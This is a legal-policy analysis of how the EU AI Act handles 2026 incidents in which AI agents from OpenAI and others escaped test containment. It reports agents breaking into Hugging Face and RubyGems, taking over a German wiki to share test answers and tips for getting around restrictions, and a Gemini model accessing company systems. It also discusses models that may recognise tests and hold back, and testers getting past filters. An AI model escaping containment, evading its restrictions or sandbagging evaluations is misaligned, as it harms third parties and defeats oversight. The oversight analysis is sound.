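Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to applying the Act to internal tests. In the text reproduced by ETO, which maintains a database of AI laws, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market. According to Digital Policy Alert's copy of the definitions, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This definition appears to exclude models used only in-house.

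The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* shows. So a company with an unreleased model can argue both that the Act doesn't apply to the testing and that the model isn't yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense.

A recital explains that the exclusion is meant to leave research and product development undisturbed until there is a product. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that a product resulting from such research must comply once it is on the market. This makes sense for most products, because a failure in testing affects only the manufacturer's laboratory, but the lawmakers were not thinking of a product that could get out of the laboratory and do damage elsewhere.

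#### Testing in the real world

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world, so one could argue that OpenAI's test lost the exclusion when the agents reached them.

The Act uses this phrase more narrowly, to mean temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. An example is a company trying out a hiring tool on real applicants. OpenAI, by contrast, planned a closed test and lost control of it. A court could still decide that the effects matter more than the plan, because otherwise a company with a badly built test environment would be better off legally than one that openly tested in public. But the court would have to stretch the definition, which also covers only AI systems, not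 models.

#### A model that was already on sale

The case for a duty to report is simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model is on the EU market, so if Sol was already on that market in July, the exclusion no longer covered it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 19 October 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The most natural reason for this distinction is that OpenAI was testing Sol, a released model, together with an unreleased one. Another company might test only unreleased models.

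OpenAI could make two replies, though neither is very strong. It could point out that it ran the models with their filters off and had never sold Sol to the public in that form. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's life, so removing a filter doesn't create a new model. OpenAI has also said that the internal model was chiefly responsible, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. But Article 3(49) covers indirect causes, so Sol doesn't have to be the main cause.

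For Anthropic too, the answer depends on whether any of the Claude models involved was on the EU market at the time.

#### When a model's life begins

The Commission has a broader argument that doesn't depend on Sol. Asked about the escapes in September 2026, it said that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the main training run until retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission's guidelines count the provider's work on the model before release as part of that life.

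Parts of the Act support this view:

- Article 52 can oblige a company to notify the Commission of a model before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act ignored models until their release.
- Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
- A recital on incident reporting covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

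The recital is the most useful of these for the Commission because it is specifically about reports. But although a recital can help a court interpret an article, it cannot overrule the article, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

One way to reconcile the texts is to read a provider's duties as extending back to a model's training once the model is on the market. The company would then have to answer for how it developed and tested that model, but not for a model it never put on the market, however long that model had existed. This reading gives effect to both Article 2(8) and the guidelines, but it makes the duty to report an escape depend on whether the company puts the model on the market, which it may decide months later.

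#### Internal use as a form of release

The Commission could also argue that the law covers models a company does not sell. It told the news service MLex (2026) that internal use, such as testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case.

The recitals offer some support for this, though it sounds strange given the definition. Under one recital, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties may apply to internal use that does affect people's rights, as breaking into other people's computers could well do.

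*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis written before the incidents, also finds that the Act can cover models a company keeps to itself. It argues that the Act applies once a company builds the model into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. It reads a separate exemption for purely scientific models narrowly, but accepts that experiments before the system enters service don't trigger the Act by themselves.

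The argument is therefore stronger for everyday internal use than for tests. If a company's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write software that the company sells, the model is being used in the EU and may be essential to a product. An evaluation in an American data centre is much closer to the research and testing that Article 2(8) excludes. In addition, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU and for the system's intended purpose.

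#### Where the lawyers and the Commission stand

Constantin reports that some lawyers think Article 2(8) puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He sees the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market, which makes it hard to apply to a model that has interacted with real systems but was never formally put on the market.

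On the other side, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out and starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to say as soon as possible how it interprets the exclusion. If the broad reading is right, he said, "the AI Act would need to be updated". He did not think a promise to judge each case individually gave companies enough legal certainty.

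The Commission has avoided taking a position on the exclusion. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. The vagueness can help the Commission, since companies that are unsure what they must report may report more than they have to. But it also leaves a company that wants to withhold a report with a respectable legal argument for doing so, and nobody will know whether that argument is right until the Court of Justice rules on it.

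### If only an unreleased model escapes

The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model discussed earlier, plans to release it on 1 September 2027. On 10 August, during tests in an American data centre, Kestrel escapes and breaks into the servers of a software company in Lyon. It copies internal documents that contain no personal data. The developer finds out on 12 August. No other model is involved.

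If the duty to report applies, the Code requires the developer to send an initial report by 17 August and, if the incident is still unresolved, an update by 14 September. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 September, it has until 19 November to send the final report.

If the developer is so alarmed that it cancels the release, Kestrel never reaches the market and the exclusion in Article 2(8) fits well. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help much, because nobody planned to test Kestrel in Lyon. Nor does the argument about internal use, because the developer was only evaluating the model and the documents contained nothing that obviously affects anyone's rights. The AI Office has known since February that Kestrel exists, because the developer had to notify it of the training run, but it may have no right to a report that Kestrel has broken into a French company.

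If the developer repairs its test environment and releases Kestrel on schedule, the Commission's case becomes much stronger, because Kestrel is then on the market and its testing is part of its lifecycle under the guidelines. The developer could still object that it had no duty to report on 17 August, when the report would have been due, and that a later release can't create that duty after the fact. Even so, the AI Office should learn about Lyon from the Model Report, because the developer could hardly explain why Kestrel's risks are acceptable without mentioning that the model had recently attacked someone. With the permitted delay, the full details might arrive on 22 September, six weeks after the break-in.

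Finally, suppose one of the agents had been running on an older model that the developer already sells in the EU. The break-in and the victim would be the same, but the developer would be in roughly OpenAI's position and would probably have to report within five days.

The company in Lyon and the public seem to have little reason to care about this difference. The duty to report is weakest for unreleased models, but if anything it should be strongest for them, because they are usually a company's most capable and the company often tests them with their safeguards off. A company could also avoid the duty by keeping its released models out of its most dangerous tests, although there is no sign that any company has done this.

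### Incidents that nobody reports

A duty to report also depends on the provider noticing the incident. In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki. The agents spent two months there and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) describes how the agents used the site to swap answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and within days the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report.

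The Commission would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and, as The Next Web points out, OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company disclosed it. It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Nobody had shown any theft or measurable damage, so the incident does not clearly match any of the Act's outcomes.

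An earlier incident caused more visible trouble but led to no formal report. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were only looking for internet access to carry out harmless tasks.

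A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Soares says the Act requires such a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes, more cautiously, that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require one. That caution seems right, because four days without new registrations is a nuisance but not obviously serious harm to property, and the exclusion for testing and development might also apply.

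Google also disclosed an incident on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The AI Office evidently did not yet have a full count from the two companies.

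GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover the wiki, and it would make Kestrel's break-in reportable even if the developer never released Kestrel. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, which the EU's reporting rules don't require.

The best objection to such a duty is that it could make companies test less. The Code calls for companies to test models hard and with few safeguards, which is when escapes are most likely. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since the company can avoid them by assessing less. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessments to prevent this. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

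Staff can also go to the AI Office themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission had launched a whistleblower tool. It could help in a case like RubyGems if somebody inside the company knows about the incident, but not if only outsiders have noticed what the agents are doing.

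## Demanding documents and answers from providers

When a provider reports an incident late, vaguely or not at all, the Commission can write to the provider to demand an explanation. Before August 2026 the provider could decline to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said in June that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

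Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand answers. In early December, a spokesperson said that requests for information were the only step the Commission had taken against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes.

### What the Commission may ask for

Article 91 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. The Commission can't use it to question an outside evaluator, the victim of a break-in or a cloud company that hosts the weights, though any of them may choose to help.

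According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

For model security, the additional information matters most. Under Article 53 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), providers keep technical documentation that covers, for example, the model's design, training and test results. Article 55 expressly requires them to document adversarial tests and serious incidents, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to document how they protect the weights. A signatory of the Code of Practice describes its protection in the Model Report anyway. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, may have no equivalent document ready, so officials have to ask about its security point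 by point.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't say how much time the deadline should allow.

Officials can ask only questions that serve the purpose stated in their request. They can ask how the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier sections, guards its weights, because Article 55 requires adequate protection. They cannot use Article 91 to obtain a list of the flaws Kestrel has found in hospital software just so that hospitals can repair them.

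Another limit probably carries over from competition law. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over incriminating facts and documents, but can't make it admit that it broke the law. If the same principle applies here, the AI Office could ask Kestrel's developer who had access to the weights, but not whether their protection was inadequate.

#### Talking first

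The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request, but the provider has no right to insist on one. A dialogue is useful mainly for finding out which records exist, so that the request can name them.

A company takes less legal risk in such informal talks than in a formal reply. The Act's penalty for misleading information covers answers to requests under Article 91, but not conversations or documents that the company volunteers. A formal request therefore gives the company a reason to check its answers, even if the request only repeats questions already answered informally.

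#### Questions from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if its experts need it for their own work. Under the procedure described in the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least a third of the members must agree, or 20 if the Panel has its full 60. One member then submits the case as rapporteur, explaining why the information is necessary and proportionate, but the AI Office may refuse.

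#### Silence and false answers

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawfare gives a lower maximum fine for these failures than for breaches of the main duties, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the same maximum for both. A provider that gives a false answer to hide weak security therefore faces the same maximum fine for the answer as for the weak security.

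A company can let its lawyers reply on its behalf, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

### Reaching a company outside the EU

Most leading providers are American or Chinese, and the Commission can't easily enforce a request for documents or answers abroad. Article 54 therefore requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. Openly released models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

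The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, and must keep a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. The AI Office can send its questions to the representative, the provider, or both. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why, which would give the Office a strong lead to investigate.

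But the representative mainly receives correspondence and keeps documents. It can produce the technical documentation, but it can't know who logged in to a server in California last week, so it has to pass that question on to the provider. The Commission also gains little by threatening the representative, because Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on their representatives.

### The first requests

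The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that sounds. He is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, acts as authorised representative for AI providers. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared during the year without enforcement.

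The August letter's title resembles a term from competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple request". In that field, the Commission must adopt a formal decision demanding the information before it can punish a company for not answering. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a serious risk.

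Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen described the questions to developers of the most advanced models. They covered:

- **Security.** How does the company protect its models and physical infrastructure, and what stops a person or another AI system from stealing a model?
- **Outside evaluation.** What access do external evaluators get, and what does the company do about their safety recommendations?
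- **Use after release.** How does the company monitor what people do with the model?

In her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin reports. She listed the same three topics in a speech in Dublin on 14 October.

The question about recommendations may be the most revealing. A signatory must already explain in its Model Report how the evaluators' work influenced its decision to release a model, and the AI Office can compare that explanation, written before release, with what the company did afterwards. The question about monitoring concerns cyber capability more than model security, because a company that doesn't monitor customers' use of its model won't notice if one of them uses it to attack a hospital.

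#### Who received them

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had responded by the time it published the interview. In October, Virkkunen confirmed in another interview that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several Chinese companies had received binding requests too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It isn't publicly known which companies these were or whether they replied.

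Some developers of advanced models received no security questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. This saves work on both sides, but those companies may have described their security without risking a fine for incorrect information.

#### The letters to more than 30 companies

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that two days after the first requests went out, a Commission spokesman said a much larger group, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Nemko Digital's summary, however, describes the letters to more than 30 companies as a separate set, in which the Commission asked how they comply with EU copyright rules, including the duty to publish a summary of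 the content used for training.

Mätzler's account helps to reconcile the two versions. He says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. This suggests that the larger group answered questions about the duties every provider has, and a smaller group also answered the security questions. That would fit the law, because a company with a modest image generator has no duty under Article 55 to protect its weights, and the Commission would have little basis for asking how it does so. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to explain their security.

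### Questions about the escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the summer's escapes, because the documents they had volunteered didn't satisfy the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called their cases the first test of the AI Act's limits.

The Scientific Panel contributed questions after its special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say:

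- in which cases their models had breached containment
- whether any of these cases affected the EU
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices

The Commission describes the Panel as contributing to the AI Office's own requests. This sounds like ordinary advice, so the experts probably didn't need the formal procedure with its one-third threshold.

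In November the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary, the report lists much the same questions and adds one about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this stops being useful if the text no longer reflects what the model is doing. It isn't clear whether the November report describes the October requests or a second round of letters.

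The question about changes is well chosen because it concerns current security practices, which usually also protect models already on the EU market. A company would find it harder to object to than a question about tests of unreleased models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those tests, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to ask about them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but their answers are not public. In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were "currently assessing" them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

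### What a letter can't find out

Officials need to know which specific records to ask for. If they ask Kestrel's developer whether its weights are adequately protected, it will say yes. They would learn more by asking for the register of every device that stored the weights on 1 October and the dates of the last two reviews of access rights. The Code calls for both the register and the reviews, so a signatory should have them. Officials may need to find out what records a non-signatory keeps before they can make an equally specific request.

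Officials can avoid part of this problem by asking about all breaches of containment, because they then don't need to have heard of a particular incident. But the company must have noticed an incident to report it. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins only after reviewing its records following OpenAI's announcement. If asked in early July whether its models had ever escaped containment, it might honestly have answered that it knew of no case. The Commission can fine a company for a negligently incomplete answer, but it would have to show that the company should have looked harder.

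Two companies may also differ in what they count as a breach of containment. If an agent finds an unintended route to the internet, downloads one file and returns to its task, one company might report a breach, while another might treat it as a bug in the test and not mention it.

The Commission also can't use a letter to obtain a measurement that nobody has made. If Kestrel's developer has never simulated a theft of the weights, it can't say how much an intruder could copy before an alarm went off. The Commission can treat the missing test as a sign of inadequate protection, but it still won't know how well the protection works. Demanding documents also gives companies an incentive not to investigate their own weaknesses thoroughly, because those that do have more embarrassing documents to hand over.

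Under Article 91, the company searches its own records and decides which of them answer the Commission's request. Officials can't arrive at its office unannounced and copy the files, as they can in competition cases.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders and employees can help officials ask better questions. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on another company's model.

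Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must describe the facts and identify the rules at issue. These companies use the model every day, so they may be the first to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. They are less likely to know how the provider stores the model's weights, and some will hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

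Employees are more likely to know about storage. Suppose one of them tells the AI Office that the register of Kestrel's weights leaves out a backup server. Officials can then ask for a list of all backups made since March, without revealing that they have a source. If the server is missing from that list too, the Commission has evidence of a false answer as well as a security problem.

Article 87 extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the AI Act. That law prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. It should protect an engineer in Dublin, but most of the relevant people work in San Francisco, and it is much less clear how the law would help an engineer there with an American employer and contract.

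### Why the answers stay secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with public security and the conduct of investigations. The Commission may ask only for strictly necessary data, and must secure it against attack and delete it when it is no longer needed.

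There is a good reason to keep information about model security secret. A thief who obtained a complete answer to the August questions would learn where the weights are, who can reach them and which alarms to avoid. The AI Office presumably now holds several such answers, which makes it an attractive target too.

But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the Commission's work. If a company gives a weak answer and officials accept it, no independent researcher can point out the mistake. The main exception is the Scientific Panel, whose members have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The AI Office can therefore involve them without making the answers public. If a case leads to proceedings to impose a fine, a separate regulation governs who may see the file and how the Commission protects confidential material in it.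 This regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission could publish more than it has. It has publicly outlined its questions about models escaping from tests, without causing any obvious harm. The number of times a company's models escaped is unlikely to be a trade secret, although the Commission could argue that publishing it would interfere with an investigation.

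### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Lawfare's article, written before the powers took effect, argues that the AI Office should start by sending letters to all signatories asking how they keep their commitments. Asking everyone would make requests a routine part of supervision rather than an accusation. It would also help the Office find gaps before they become accepted practice. The Office could compare the answers, making it easier to spot a company whose security is well below its rivals'.

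The Commission is also legally required to request information before it tests a model to check compliance. It may test only where the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This requirement does not apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, for which the Act has a separate route.

The pace is also normal for the Commission. Lawfare compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply with that law from August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken about as long. However, the Commission did not fine X until December 2025.

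Critics think this pace doesn't suit AI. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In November, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. They want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

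The complaint about speed is fair for the escapes. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and more than four months later officials were still reading the answers. If the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can handle doubles every six months, the wait lasted most of one doubling period. But part of the delay was unavoidable because the Commission couldn't demand anything until August.

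The letter's other complaint, which seems more serious, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Requesting information faster wouldn't solve this problem, because checking the answers takes technical staff, and the AI Office had only about 40 people working on AI safety in 2026. Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends increasing the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

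## Testing and inspecting a model

A provider can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about how well its safeguards work. Article 92 of the AI Act therefore lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. These tests, called "evaluations" in the Act, can cover the provider's security as well as the model's hacking ability.

### When the Commission may test

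The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the provider's answers to requests for information are insufficient. To investigate systemic risks at EU level, it may evaluate only systemic-risk models, but it doesn't have to request information first.

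Suppose Kestrel, the imaginary model that is good at hacking, has a developer who gives officials a vague answer about how the weights are encrypted. The officials can then inspect the encryption under the compliance ground. If they fear that criminals are about to use Kestrel to attack European hospitals, they can test the model without requesting information first.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act gives the Board no veto and sets no time limit for the consultation. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). In an urgent case, the Office would presumably have to consult the members in writing or call an extra meeting.

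The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before it requests access.

Here too, a company could cite the Act's exclusion for research and testing to refuse access to a model it hasn't released, arguing that the Act doesn't yet apply. Unless the Court of Justice rejects that argument, the Commission can most safely use this power on models already on the EU market.

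### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Act mentions one trigger in particular for a risk investigation, a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Panel may send one if it has reason to suspect a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The second ground could help with a small model that is unusually good at hacking. The alert must set out the facts and the Panel's reasons.

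The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half the Panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 votes if the Panel has its full 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information in the meantime, and the alert doesn't count as complete until that information arrives. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for this, although the Office must give reasons when it turns down the Panel's request for information from a provider.

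Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends a month investigating Kestrel on her own initiative would apparently not be paid. Three members can ask for a hearing to gather evidence, but the Commission must publish its conclusions and name who took part, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

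There was no public sign of an alert by early December 2026. The Panel's known contribution on the summer's escapes was the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic that followed its special meeting on 9 October. That day, Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). An alert would have added little, because the AI Office was already investigating both companies and an alert gives it no extra powers. Alerts would matter more if the experts saw a danger that the Office had missed or preferred not to pursue.

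### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software send requests to a model. It also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what these can include.

The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, tools and components it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The decision may also set minimum requirements for the model's speed and how much work it can handle at once. Under Article 92, the request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing it.

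The regulation lists several kinds of access without defining them. For Kestrel, each could answer a different question:

| Access | What testers could find out |
|---|---|
| API | How well Kestrel hacks, and how often it refuses |
| Internal access | What it can do with the filters off and the tools that staff use |
| Source code | How the filters and test environments work |
| Weights | How easily a thief could train the refusals out of a stolen copy |
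| Hosting infrastructure | Who can reach the weights, and whether an alarm goes off when somebody copies them |
| System state during use | Whether Kestrel recognises a test and holds back |

Access may match what the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. So if the developer's own testers can switch off Kestrel's filters, the company can't easily tell the Commission that switching them off is impossible.

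The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. An official checking whether customers can misuse Kestrel would struggle to justify demanding its weights.

A provider might also argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, which mentions source code but not weights or data centres. The Commission can reply that the Act's wording about further technical means is deliberately open, and that Article 92 requires it to set the detailed arrangements. That reply seems strong, especially for hosting infrastructure, because Article 55 requires adequate protection of a model's physical infrastructure and officials can't verify this by prompting the model.

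#### Restrictions that spoil a test

Providers must ensure that the access has no technical or other constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. If the purpose is to measure a model's hacking ability, automatically suspending the account of anyone who asks for attack code would clearly be a breach. Terms of use that forbid testers to write such code would probably be one too.

But the Commission relies on the provider to grant access. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation lets officials force their way into a data centre or take control of a server. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it but still can't run the test.

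#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable logs of the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and block those exact requests without fixing the underlying weakness. It could also work out from the questions what the officials suspect.

This protection also makes intrusions harder to detect, because companies use logs to notice them. If somebody stole a tester's password while the logs were off, the developer might not notice. If Kestrel escaped during the test, investigators would lack a record of how it happened. A sensible decision would require the developer to switch off logging only for the testers' accounts and the Commission to keep its own records.

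### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can find experts for an evaluation in three ways. It can publish a call for applicants, possibly to build a list it can later choose from without a new selection procedure. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is likely to be quickest. Or it can buy the work through public procurement. The selection rules don't require the experts to be European, which is useful because Europe has a shortage of qualified testers.

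Experts must be independent of AI providers. In judging this, the Commission has to consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission

The rule about contracts could exclude some of the best candidates. People learn to test the most advanced models mainly by working with the companies that build them, and outside testing firms often have contracts with several of these companies. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has had one. The Commission probably needs that flexibility, though a provider that dislikes the result could complain about the tester's contracts.

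A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations about an expert's independence or qualifications, but it can't veto the appointment. Its objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

If the Commission asks a Panel member to evaluate a model, it must also consider whether this would compromise any work the member is already doing for the Panel. If it would, the Commission gives the Panel work to somebody else.

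### A test of Kestrel

Suppose that in late September 2027 Kestrel's developer opens the model to all paying customers, relying on filters to block requests for help with hacking. Two members of the Scientific Panel find a way past the filters. Kestrel then writes them a working attack on software that many European hospitals use. If everybody moves quickly, the case could go like this:

| Date | Step |
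|---|---|
| 4 October 2027 | The Panel votes for a qualified alert |
| 18 October | The AI Office decides that it wants to evaluate Kestrel, and consults the Board |
| 29 October | The Board gives its views |
| 8 November | The Commission adopts the access decision |
| 22 November | The developer provides access |
| 17 December | The testers finish 20 business days of work |

The only deadline the law sets is the two weeks for handling the alert. The Commission chooses the deadline for access, and the developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before that deadline passes.

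In its decision, the Commission asks for the public version of Kestrel, an unfiltered version, and the tools the developer's testers use. It doesn't ask for the weights, because it is examining what customers can do with the model.

The decision also requires the developer to let the testers run at least 50 attempts at once. The testers have 100 hacking tasks and want to give Kestrel ten attempts at each, with six hours per attempt. Those 6,000 hours of testing would take 250 days if Kestrel could work on only one attempt at a time, but running 50 at once cuts this to five days. The testers repeat the exercise under three conditions, so they need 15 days of running time in all.

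They count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds:

| Condition | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No filters | 60 |
| Filters on, plain requests | 3 |
| Filters on, testers try to get around them | 45 |

The developer wrote in its Model Report that the filters stop 95% of the attacks Kestrel could otherwise carry out. This is correct for plain requests, where they stop 57 out of 60. Against people who make an effort, they stop only 15 out of 60. The other 45 attacks still succeed, and with 100 tasks that figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is far too small to support the developer's claim.

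The AI Office now knows that the filters are weak, but it still has to show that the developer broke the law. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many tasks a public model may solve. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone won't solve this kind of problem, because the Office still depends on definitions that providers largely control. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

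A taxonomy would make it easier to compare Kestrel's developer with its rivals, but it wouldn't set the missing limit. For now, the AI Office's best argument would come from the developer's own Framework. If the company wrote there that it would release a model like Kestrel to the public only with filters that withstand skilled attackers, the test shows that it broke that rule. Otherwise, the Office would have to argue that the company should have set such a condition.

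### Keeping weights and test results safe

The easiest way for the Commission to protect a model's weights is to avoid taking a copy. The regulation refers to access to weights, which testers can have on the provider's own machines, so there is no second set of files to steal. But the provider controls those machines and may be able to watch the testers even after disabling the ordinary logs. The provider's machines are probably good enough for testing hacking ability through an API. If officials suspect the provider of cheating, they have more reason to want a copy, but they would then be responsible for protecting an extremely valuable file.

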